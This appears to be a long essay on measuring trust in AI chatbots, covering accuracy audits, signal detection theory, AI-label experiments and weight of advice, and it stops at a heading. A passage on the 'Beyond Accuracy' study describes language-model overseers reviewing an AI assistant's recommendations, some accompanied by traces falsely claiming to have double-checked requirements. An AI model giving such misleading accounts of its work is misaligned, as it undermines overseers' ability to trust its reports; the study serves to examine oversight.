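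NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of a narrower skill. NPR, an American broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. For each story, they wrote a neutral question (did this happen?) and a leading one (why did this happen?). In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

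An answer counted as a debunk only if the chatbot challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. Some failures were partial. For example, Meta AI repeated a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, but added in the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation. NPR also did not check every sentence, so an answer could include a wrong date and still count as a debunk.

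This test is unusual because it compares chatbots with search engines, which many people would otherwise use. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots left the false stories entirely unchallenged less often than search engines did, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did so more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat 75% as a measure of chatbots' general reliability, but it doesn't undermine the comparison, since the search engines faced the same questions.

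Most audits put each question to a chatbot once, or once per language. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in autumn 2026, put 22 questions to leading AI models every day for ten weeks. If a chatbot gets a question right on 56 days out of 70, a one-day audit will usually record a correct answer, and auditors who repeat the test a month later may mistake a bad day for a decline. Daily testing reveals this variation, but 1,540 answers from one chatbot would still cover only 22 questions.

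In Full Fact's test, the models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive civic topics. But they sometimes presented old information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as though they applied everywhere. Full Fact (2026) had published a less favorable test in August, in which several models repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims online, even though Full Fact had already written about them. The two sets of results don't conflict, because the August questions were about falsehoods already in circulation.

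### Why one level of trust cannot fit every chatbot

NewsGuard's regular audits report one combined figure for all the chatbots. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that every major chatbot has repeated false claims, and that publishing individual scores would draw undue attention to the worst performer. A combined figure is a reasonable way to put pressure on the industry, but it gives users no basis for trusting one chatbot more than another.

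The differences between models can be large. In its *AA-Omniscience* test, the firm Artificial Analysis asks AI models hard factual questions and records whether each model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines to answer. The "hallucination rate" it reported in autumn 2026 was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

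These figures measure how often a model guesses when it fails to answer correctly. Of the questions that Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining to answer. This does not mean that 59% of all its answers were wrong.

| Out of 100 questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 6 |
| Declined to answer | 8 | 54 |
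| Guessing rate | 12 of 20, or 60% | 6 of 60, or 10% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 80 of 92, or 87% | 40 of 46, or 87% |

Model X is six times as likely as Model Y to guess, but the answers they give are equally likely to be right. A user deciding how far to believe an answer needs the figure in the last row.

We can estimate that row for two of the real models. The firm also publishes an index that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, on which Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. Combined with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus 5.5 got about 65% right and 17% wrong. When Carbon gave an answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with 79% for Opus 5.5. Someone who expected any AI's answers to be right 86% of the time would trust Carbon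 too little and Opus 5.5 too much.

The test covers recall of difficult facts, so its percentages don't apply to a chatbot that can search the web. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, turning off web search cut accuracy by 31% to 46%. The recall test's percentages also go out of date quickly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the leading model's index score was 13 when that test was new in 2025.

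Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" in different ways. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% on launch day and changed it to 2% a few hours later. The figure for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is 30 times as high. The newer model is unlikely to guess 30 times as often, so the two figures almost certainly come from different questions, different denominators or both.

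### Whether newspapers would do better

People who doubt editors and chatbots equally may be wrong about one of them. To find out, we would have to grade human journalism by the same rubric as chatbots, but the EBU's journalists graded only chatbots. According to the audit's conclusion, all media organizations occasionally make errors of the same type, but news organizations have robust ways of correcting them.

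Researchers have measured newspaper errors since the 1930s, usually by asking the people cited in a story whether it was accurate. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier did this with 14 American newspapers. The people who replied found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories that had cited them. In the EBU audit, 48% of chatbot answers had some factual inaccuracy, but the lower figure does not by itself show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers were.

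That conclusion doesn't follow. The people in a story know things that no outside grader could, such as their own job title and what they actually told the reporter, and they may also object to coverage that is merely unflattering. A news story usually contains more claims than a chatbot's answer, so it has more chances to contain an error. Maier's stories were also local, and the reporters had to gather the facts themselves. The EBU's questions were about world events that many news organizations had already covered, and the chatbots drew on that coverage. A chatbot that faithfully repeated a newspaper's error would also be wrong.

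In a fairer test, journalists would answer the same 30 questions, and graders would score their answers mixed in with the chatbots' without knowing who wrote each one. Chatbots answer in seconds, but the organizers would have to decide how long to give the journalists, since a reporter with an afternoon would do much better than one with five minutes.

### Counting people and counting answers

Even a perfect audit would not be directly comparable with the surveys, because 20% is the share of people who say they trust news from chatbots and 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue. We can't subtract one from the other, and an audit result of 45% doesn't imply that 55% of people, or any other share, ought to trust chatbots.

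The EBU's foreword comes close to this mistake. It cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults said they completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries, and calls their confidence misplaced. That criticism is fair for anyone who took "completely" to mean that AI never makes mistakes. But it leaves out the other two-thirds, who might expect 95 good summaries out of 100 or only 10.

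Suppose a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 news questions right. In one town, everyone expects 80 right answers, but only 20% of people think that is good enough to trust the chatbot. In a second town, 20% of people expect 100 right answers and trust it, while the rest expect 50 and don't. A survey would report 20% trust in both towns, even though only the people in the first town are perfectly calibrated.

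Asking people how many of 100 answers they expect to be right avoids this problem, as long as pollsters name the chatbot and version, show a few of the questions and explain what "right" means. On the EBU's figures, the correct reply would be 80 if "right" means free of significant inaccuracies, 55 if it means free of significant issues of any kind and 19 if it means flawless. Pollsters should also publish the spread of replies, because the average in the second town is 60, a number nobody there gave. And they should let people say they don't know, since otherwise many may just say 50.

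One such question would measure calibration, and a second would measure resolution. Pollsters could show people the EBU's six easiest questions and its six hardest, and ask about each set separately. About 85 in 100 answers to the easy questions had no significant issues other than sourcing, compared with 56 in 100 for the hard ones. Someone like Ruth might guess 75 and 50, which are both a little low but preserve most of the difference, while Colin would give the same number for both sets.

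## Separating discernment from blanket doubt

To find out whether people believe a chatbot's right answers and doubt its wrong ones, researchers show them a mix of both and record which they accept. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that counting correct judgments can give the same score to someone who believes everything and someone who believes nothing. If half of the answers are right, each of them will be correct half the time.

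Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish discerning people from those who doubt all AI advice. It treats a person's judgments as depending on both discernment, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the response criterion, which is how much evidence the person demands before accepting an answer.

### How the method works

The theory assumes that every answer strikes a reader as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but both kinds vary, so some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. A graph of how often each level of convincingness occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one for right ones. The reader sets a cutoff and accepts only the answers above it.

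Discernment, written d' and pronounced "d-prime," is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the reader's line, counting from the midpoint between the peaks. Researchers can't see the curves or the line, but they can estimate both numbers from H, the share of right answers a person accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers the same person accepts:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

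c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. The same change in percentage points moves z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.10.

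A d' of 0 means a person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A c of 0 means they are as likely to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. A positive c indicates more doubt, and a negative c indicates more willingness to believe.

### Three people and two kinds of doubt

Suppose Anna, Ben and Clare each judge 1,000 answers from a chatbot, of which 500 are right and 500 are wrong.

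| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | H − F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Ben | 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.41 | 1.37 | 0.68 |
| Clare | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

For Anna, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524. Her d' is the difference between them, 1.37. Their sum is 0.318, and her c is half of that with the sign reversed, −0.16.

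Ben is more skeptical than Anna but no less discerning. He accepts half of the right answers and 8.6% of the wrong ones, and Anna would accept the same share of wrong answers if she became strict enough to accept only half of the right ones. Clare also accepts half of the right answers, but she accepts 30% of the wrong ones, so her skepticism protects her much less than Ben's protects him.

The example also shows why a study needs both right and wrong answers. Anna and Clare would look identical in a study that used only wrong answers, and Ben would look like the best judge of the three. A study that used only right answers couldn't distinguish Ben from Clare.

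The formulas don't work for Colin, who rejects everything, because his H and F are both 0 and z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually get around this by adding 0.5 to each count of acceptances and 1 to each total, which gives Colin a d' of 0 and a c of about 3.1. He may still be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but this can't be seen from his decisions. To find out, a researcher would have to ask him which answers he finds most convincing.

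Estimates for individuals are also rough unless each person judges a lot of answers. If Anna and Clare each judged ten right and ten wrong answers, the standard error of d' would be about 0.6 for each of them, so the gap of 0.84 between them could easily be due to chance. With 100 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.2.

### The dispute over difference scores

Many researchers measure discernment more simply, as H − F or, when people rate items on a scale, as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment and describe this subtraction as the usual method. They mainly criticize studies that show people only false items. With only false items, researchers can't distinguish someone who recognizes falsehoods from someone who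 doubts all news, so a warning that made people doubt everything would appear to succeed. That warning could do more harm than good, because true news is much more common than false news.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, also want studies to include true items, but they object to the subtraction because its result depends on people's criteria. Ben scores 0.41 and Anna scores 0.50, although they are equally discerning.

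Rating scales can make the problem worse, since extra doubt can raise a difference score as well as lower it. Higham and colleagues modeled hypothetical raters scoring headlines from 1 to 7, and kept the distributions for true and false headlines one standard deviation apart so that discernment never changed. True headlines scored 0.997 points higher than false ones when raters spread their ratings across the scale, 1.184 points higher when they became stricter, and 2.180 points higher when they were neutral but gave mostly 1s and 7s.

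Higham had run into the same problem when marking essays. In Canada the average mark was about 70%, but in the UK 70% is a first-class mark, so after moving there he re-marked his first batch to bring the average down to about 62%. He hadn't changed his mind about which essays were good and which were poor, but he now required better work for each mark.

I think each side is right about a different question. When half of the items are true, the share of correct judgments is (1 + H − F) / 2, which is 75% for Anna and 71% for Ben. Anna ends up with more accurate beliefs on this set of answers, and Guay and colleagues want to promote accurate beliefs. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Anna is better at telling true answers from false ones. Guay and colleagues also advise looking at true and false items separately. This would show that Ben accepts fewer of both, but a researcher would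 need d' or a similar measure to tell whether he is less discerning. The distinction matters most in tests of warnings and training, where a change in criterion can be mistaken for an improvement in discernment.

### ROC curves and unequal spread

Higham and colleagues instead recommend the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the combinations of H and F that a person would produce by being stricter or more lenient. Participants rate how believable each answer is. The researcher first treats only the top rating as acceptance and calculates H and F, then treats the top two ratings as acceptance, and so on down the scale. Each step gives one point on a graph with F along the bottom and H up the side. Anna and Ben fall on the same curve, and Clare falls on a lower one. Someone with no discernment would produce a straight diagonal line.

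The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more convincing than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for someone who is guessing, 64% for Clare, 83% for both Anna and Ben, and 100% for someone with perfect discernment. Across the three sets of imaginary ratings, the area varied by only 1.9 percentage points, while the difference score more than doubled.

Ratings also help with another weakness of d', which is that its formula assumes the two bell curves are equally wide. Real data often violate this assumption, according to decidables' *Unequal Variance*, an online explanation of the theory. Data from recognition memory studies do so consistently.

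Suppose right answers vary one and a half times as much as wrong ones in how convincing they look. A reader who accepts 75% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones will have a d' of 1.17. If the same reader becomes stricter and accepts 50% and 6.7%, d' rises to 1.50, so the reader looks more discerning but is only more cautious. If wrong answers vary more, cautious people look less discerning than they are. Chatbots' wrong answers could well vary more, since they range from obvious blunders to invented citations that look perfect.

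Anna and Ben are therefore equally discerning only if the curves are equally wide. Researchers with ratings can check the widths by plotting z(H) against z(F) for each step of the scale. If the theory's bell curves fit well and the widths are equal, the points will fall on a line with a slope of 1. In the example with more varied right answers, the slope would be two-thirds.

### How much doubt is the right amount

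Whether Anna or Ben has the better criterion depends on the base rate, which here means the share of the chatbot's answers that are right. If accepting a wrong answer is exactly as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion is:

best c = ln(share wrong / share right) / d'

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from the rule of accepting an answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. Both the chatbot's record and how convincing the answer looks are evidence about whether it is right, so the better the record, the less convincing an answer has to look to be worth accepting.

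When half of the answers are right, the two shares are equal, so the logarithm is 0 and the best c is 0. When 90% are right, the logarithm of one-ninth is −2.20, and dividing by Anna's d' of 1.37 gives a best c of about −1.6. With that criterion she would accept 99% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones. Wrong answers are so rare in this case that rejecting more of them would mean rejecting a larger number of right ones.

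The next table shows how many mistakes each person would make in 100 answers if their H and F stayed the same whatever the source.

| | 20% right | 50% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 28 | 25 | 21 |
| Ben | 17 | 29 | 46 |
| Clare | 34 | 40 | 48 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 50 | 10 |
| Someone who rejects everything | 20 | 50 | 90 |
| Someone with Anna's d' and the best c | 16 | 25 | 9 |

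Ben's doubt is almost ideal for the poor source. For the good source, he makes more than twice as many mistakes as Anna, and both do worse than someone who accepts everything. Colin would beat Anna on the poor source by rejecting every answer.

The best criterion also depends on how discerning a person is. With Clare's d' of 0.52 and a source that is right 90% of the time, the best c is −4.2, which in practice means accepting every answer. Someone who can't judge individual answers well should go by the source's record, at least when they can't check the answers.

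The best criterion can change greatly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give a version of the rule that accounts for this. For chatbot answers, it amounts to dividing the share that are wrong by the share that are right, then multiplying by how many times as bad it is to accept a wrong answer as to reject a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the best c for a source that is right 90% of the time rises from −1.6 to 0. Ben's criterion would be best for the same source if accepting a wrong answer were about 23 times as bad. That ratio might be reasonable for the dose of a medicine, but it is hard to justify for most of what people ask.

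A study in which half of the answers are wrong therefore can't show whether people are too trusting or too doubtful in daily use. Suppose the participants normally use a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and in the laboratory they apply the criterion that is ideal for that chatbot. They will accept 82% of the wrong answers, and the researcher may call them gullible. Participants with a c of 0 will look balanced, but if they behave the same way at home, they will misjudge 25 of every 100 answers, compared with 9 under the ideal criterion. They may also behave differently at home, because people who notice that many of the test's answers are wrong have good reason to become stricter.

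A realistic test creates a different problem because it includes few wrong answers. If a participant judges 40 answers and 90% are right, that person's F is based on only four decisions. One solution is to measure discernment with an even mix of right and wrong answers, then give other groups different mixes to see whether their criteria move in the right direction.

### What people do with true and false news

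*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 articles on experiments of this kind, in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false news. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 results were in the same direction.

Pfänder and Altay also measured "skepticism bias," which compares how far ratings of true news fall short of the ideal with how far ratings of false news exceed it. The bias was 0.32 standard deviations, so people doubted true news a little more than they believed false news. On a scale where 0 means false and 1 means true, the average rating, before any weighting of the studies, was 0.60 for true news and 0.36 for false news, so ratings of true news were 0.40 too low and ratings of false news were 0.36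 too high.

These averages don't describe everyone. In the 22 articles with data on individuals, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news. About 59% leaned toward doubt and 35% toward belief.

Politics affected doubt much more than discernment. The skepticism bias was −0.20 for news that suited participants' politics, which was not clearly different from zero, and 0.58 for news that went against them. Participants were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases, so politics mainly changed how much evidence they demanded. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, treat this "myside bias" as a third factor, separate from discernment and from a person's overall threshold for believing things. Generalized skepticism would show up in the overall threshold. A partisan who is strict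 with one side and lenient with the other could have an average c of 0 despite being far from open-minded.

Most of the articles reported only average ratings, so Pfänder and Altay had to use difference scores, which have the weakness that Higham and colleagues describe. Where they had the raw data, they repeated the analysis with d' and c, and the main findings held. But the response scale seems to affect the skepticism bias, which was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, 0.22 in those with a yes-or-no question and almost zero in those with a seven-point scale. These studies may also have differed in other ways, so the scale is not necessarily the cause.

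The choice of false news is a more serious limitation. Nearly all the studies took their false items from fact-checking websites, and fact-checkers don't choose stories at random. In three papers, researchers instead collected new headlines automatically and had people judge them soon after publication. The 10,170 participants, all in the United States, were less discerning than average and leaned toward belief. The finding that people doubt true news too much may therefore depend on which false stories researchers pick.

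Pfänder and Altay argue that even if the two errors were the same size, doubting true news might do more damage, because people see far more true news than false. The calculation for Ben and the good source supports this, but it assumes that people judge news at home as strictly as they do when a researcher asks them whether a headline is accurate. These experiments can't establish that.

### Applying the method to AI answers

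Some recent work uses signal detection theory to study AI models rather than people's trust in them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to the confidence that language models express in their own answers, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to whether models act when they should. A September 2026 study is also not about people's trust, though readers could easily mistake it for evidence about human overseers.

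*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a "procedural trace," a description of the steps an AI has supposedly taken, makes an overseer more gullible. The overseers were five language models, and no people took part. Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations from an AI assistant, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The overseer could always see a customer review that exposed the problem. Some recommendations had no trace, while others had a detailed one in which the assistant claimed to have checked every requirement.

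Detailed traces did not make the overseers gullible. They caught almost every wrong recommendation with or without a trace, but they also became more suspicious of right ones. When the reviews carried no label to show which restaurant they described, the overseers rejected 39% of right recommendations without a trace and 60% with a detailed one. By the convention used for Anna and Ben, c rose from 0.94 to 1.59, while d' changed much less, from 2.42 to 2.66. (Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive response, so their values of c have the opposite sign.)

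The effect varied widely between models. The share of correct recommendations that Alibaba's Qwen model rejected rose from 58% with no trace to 96% with the most elaborate trace. That trace included a false claim to have double-checked the requirement that a wrong recommendation broke. For two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models, the share rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Qwen was also about as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. Labeling the reviews reduced false rejections for every model, but in the three most affected models, false rejections still rose as the traces became more detailed.

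There is strong evidence that traces changed the overseers' criterion, but weaker evidence that they left discernment unchanged, because the errors were so easy to catch. At each level of detail, the overseers judged about 285 wrong recommendations with unlabeled reviews. They missed about four when they saw no trace and none when they saw a detailed one, so the estimates of d' depend on a handful of mistakes and on the correction for zeros. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a trace might still hide a less obvious error.

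Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile also depends on how many recommendations are wrong. By their calculation, when half are wrong, it is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation is about 15 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If only 10% were wrong, and people still accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones at the same rates, it would have to be about 135 times as harmful.

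People may react to explanations in the opposite way. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers an AI extracted from documents, and those who saw explanations written by a language model were less likely to detect errors. People can detect fewer errors because their discernment is poorer or because their criterion is more lenient. A lenient reader may only need to know how often the AI is wrong, while an undiscerning one needs better evidence about each answer.

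*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed signal detection theory for studying how people catch an AI's mistakes. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used the theory to analyze over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. Most of the AI systems were classifiers that chose between two options, not chatbots. When the AI disagreed with a person's own judgment, people adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Treating these averages as one person's H and F gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were less discerning than Clare and nearly as doubtful as Ben.

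The best c depends on how often the AI was right when it and the person disagreed, which was about 62% of the time, compared with 77% overall. With a rate of 62% and a d' of 0.43, the best c is about −1.1, so people were much too doubtful on average, although pooling such different tasks makes this a rough estimate. They ended up with the right answer in about 52% of disagreements, compared with the roughly 62% they would have got right by always accepting the AI's answer.

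## Whether the same content counts for less when it is attributed to AI

People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analyzed rejected a lot of correct advice from AI systems. They may have doubted it because it came from an AI, or because they doubt anyone who disagrees with them. Researchers separate these explanations with attribution experiments, in which everyone reads the same content but some people are told it came from a human and others that it came from an AI. If researchers assign these labels at random, any difference between the groups' average ratings is an effect of the label.

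A lower rating for content attributed to AI can reflect either prejudice or sensible caution. Suppose people rate an article 70 out of 100 when they think a journalist wrote it and 60 when they think an AI did. The lower rating is sensible if AI articles contain more errors and prejudiced if they don't. Most attribution experiments don't vary accuracy, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. A result of no difference is just as hard to interpret, because people who know that two sources are equally good will rate them the same, and so will people who doubt every source.

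### Crossing the source with its accuracy

A better design varies the adviser's label and accuracy independently. In this invented example, a researcher tells each of four groups that its adviser is either a human or an AI and got either 90 or 60 of the last 100 questions right. Each row shows how much the groups might trust the adviser.

| | Human, 90% right | Human, 60% right | AI, 90% right | AI, 60% right |
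|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that follows accuracy | 85% | 60% | 85% | 60% |
| A fixed penalty for AI | 85% | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Doubt about AI whatever its record | 85% | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Doubt about everyone | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

If the researcher had used only the advisers who were right 90% of the time, the trust gap between human and AI would be zero in the top and bottom rows, and the researcher could not distinguish generalized skeptics from people whose trust is well calibrated. With only the 60% advisers, the gap would be 15 points in both middle rows, and the researcher could not distinguish people who still respond to an AI's record from people who don't.

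Researchers can also show people both right and wrong answers under each label. Suppose Anna accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones when they are attributed to a human. If she accepts 80% and 15% when they are attributed to an AI, the AI label has made her more discerning. If she accepts 63% and 30%, it has made her less discerning. If she accepts 63% and 15%, she has become stricter but no more or less discerning (her d' is 1.37 under both labels).

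Extra strictness could still be either caution or prejudice. By the formula for the best criterion, this much strictness is about right if the human is correct 90% of the time and the AI 82%, but a mistake if they are equally reliable. Varying the answers shows what kind of doubt a label produces, but judging whether that doubt is justified also requires knowing how often each source has been right.

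### News labeled as AI-generated

Early experiments on this question tested programs that wrote short news reports from data. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Graefe and Bohlken found that readers considered human-written and automated news equally credible, but rated human-written news slightly better in quality and much more readable. People also rated articles higher simply because they were told a human wrote them. *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public* points out that most of this research used topics such as weather forecasts, earthquakes and financial reports, which leave little room for interpretation.

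Longoni and colleagues (2022) told some American readers that an AI had written ordinary headlines that were actually written by people. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports that the AI label lowered perceived accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when readers saw only one kind of label and by 3.6 points when they saw both kinds. Comparison seems to matter for other content too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which calling an Airbnb profile AI-written reduced trust only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

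In their first experiment, from 2023, Altay and Gilardi showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had rewritten half of each kind. Some groups saw an AI label on the rewritten headlines, and one group also saw it on headlines that humans had written. This design separated three things that usually go together: whether a headline is true, who wrote it and who the reader thinks wrote it.

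Labeling ChatGPT's headlines as "AI-generated" lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. The effect was about the same for true and false headlines, and ratings fell similarly for human-written headlines that were mislabeled as AI-generated. A "false" label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.58 points, so readers did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false." They still rated true headlines well above false ones.

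Without labels, readers rated ChatGPT's versions as 0.23 points more accurate than the originals. Labeling them as AI lowered their ratings by almost the same amount. A study that compared only labeled AI headlines with unlabeled human ones might therefore have found no difference, which could be mistaken for evidence that labels don't matter.

The second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, tested why readers doubted the headlines. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant an AI had polished a journalist's article, and others that an AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The label had no clear effect on ratings in either group. It lowered ratings by 0.08 points among people who read that an AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by 0.10 points among people who got no explanation. Without an explanation, readers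 apparently assume that nobody supervised the AI.

Altay and Gilardi call this assumption unrealistic, because large news organizations supervise their use of AI. But someone who thinks that nobody checked an article has a good reason to trust it less, even if that belief is wrong, and a better label could correct the belief. A study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi summarize, fits this explanation. An AI label made full articles seem less trustworthy, but the effect was much smaller when the articles listed the sources that the AI had used.

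### More recent evidence on labels

Most of these experiments recruited volunteers from online panels, who may not resemble the public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) instead used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income styled as a BBC web page. For half of them, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The statement lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range, almost the same as the 4.2% in Altay and Gilardi's first experiment.

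The British experiment did not vary the article's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the drop was sensible. People who saw the label were less interested in the policy, but they supported it as much as everyone else and worried no more about online misinformation. Wang and colleagues expected the label to have a larger effect on people who had just read an explanation of generative AI, but the effect was smaller. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many British people had never heard of ChatGPT, so some of the doubt may have come from unfamiliarity that has since faded.

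Labels also seem to have little effect on persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Whether the label named an AI or a human expert made no difference, although most people believed the label. Readers can therefore rate an article as slightly less accurate because of its label and still be persuaded by it.

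Across all kinds of products and advice, people are mildly averse to AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, puts the average aversion at 0.21 standard deviations. The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from an aversion of 1.2 standard deviations to a preference for AI of 0.8. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, that offers a possible explanation. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and otherwise they preferred humans. An average across studies therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose.

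Participants' role may also matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates people who only evaluate advice from those who have to decide whether to follow it, and reports a strong preference for human advice among the latter.

### Style, content and the name

Holding the wording fixed leaves out the effect of writing style, and real chatbots don't write like real experts. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) compared the same financial recommendation written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, with the same facts, figures and reasoning. The 285 participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on 9 of 10 measures, and on 8 of 10 when there were no labels. Correct labels had little additional effect. Mislabeling the AI-style advice raised its ratings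 for overall quality by 0.42 standard deviations.

*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) also varied style and label separately, across eight financial decisions, and again found that style affected how people judged the message more than the label did. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. An experiment that changes only the name can therefore miss most of the reason people rate a chatbot's advice differently from an expert's. The recommendation was the same in every version, so style was a poor guide to its accuracy.

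Reading the advice can also matter more than knowing its source. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) let participants choose between GPT-4's advice and the columnist's on dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would rather hear from a human. Among people who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human's when the sources were named, and 46.3% did when the sources were hidden.

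The effect of attribution is the gap between the last two figures, about 7 percentage points. The larger fall, of 19 points, came when people had advice to read, but the question had also changed. The group that saw no advice said whom they would prefer to ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. A poll that asks people whether they want ethical advice from an AI measures that initial preference, which seems to be a poor guide to how they will judge the advice itself.

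### How far people move toward a number

When advice is a number, researchers can measure reliance without asking anyone for a rating. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a man and guesses that he weighs 143 pounds. They then receive advice that he weighs 163 pounds and change their answer to 151. They moved 8 pounds out of a possible 20, so the weight they gave the advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close. An average of 0.4 could mean that everyone moved 40% of the way, or that 40% of people adopted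 the advice and the rest ignored it.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this method to test whether people discount advice from algorithms. In one experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph and then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for people who thought the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 for those who thought it was the average guess of other people. The difference was similar for predictions of how songs would rank in the charts (0.37 and 0.21) and of how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26).

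Logg and colleagues named this preference "algorithm appreciation". When 119 other researchers predicted the results of the attraction experiment, they instead expected people to give more weight to human advice, by 0.14 on average. Seeing an algorithm make mistakes can turn people against it, but the participants had not seen any.

People may also say they distrust an algorithm when they are just confident in their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues asked people whose estimate should determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. A study that only has people choose between an algorithm and themselves can't separate distrust of algorithms from self-confidence.

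Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 professionals who worked in American national security and to 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people, so they looked like generalized skeptics with no particular prejudice against algorithms. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's because the public made better use of it.

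### The best weight

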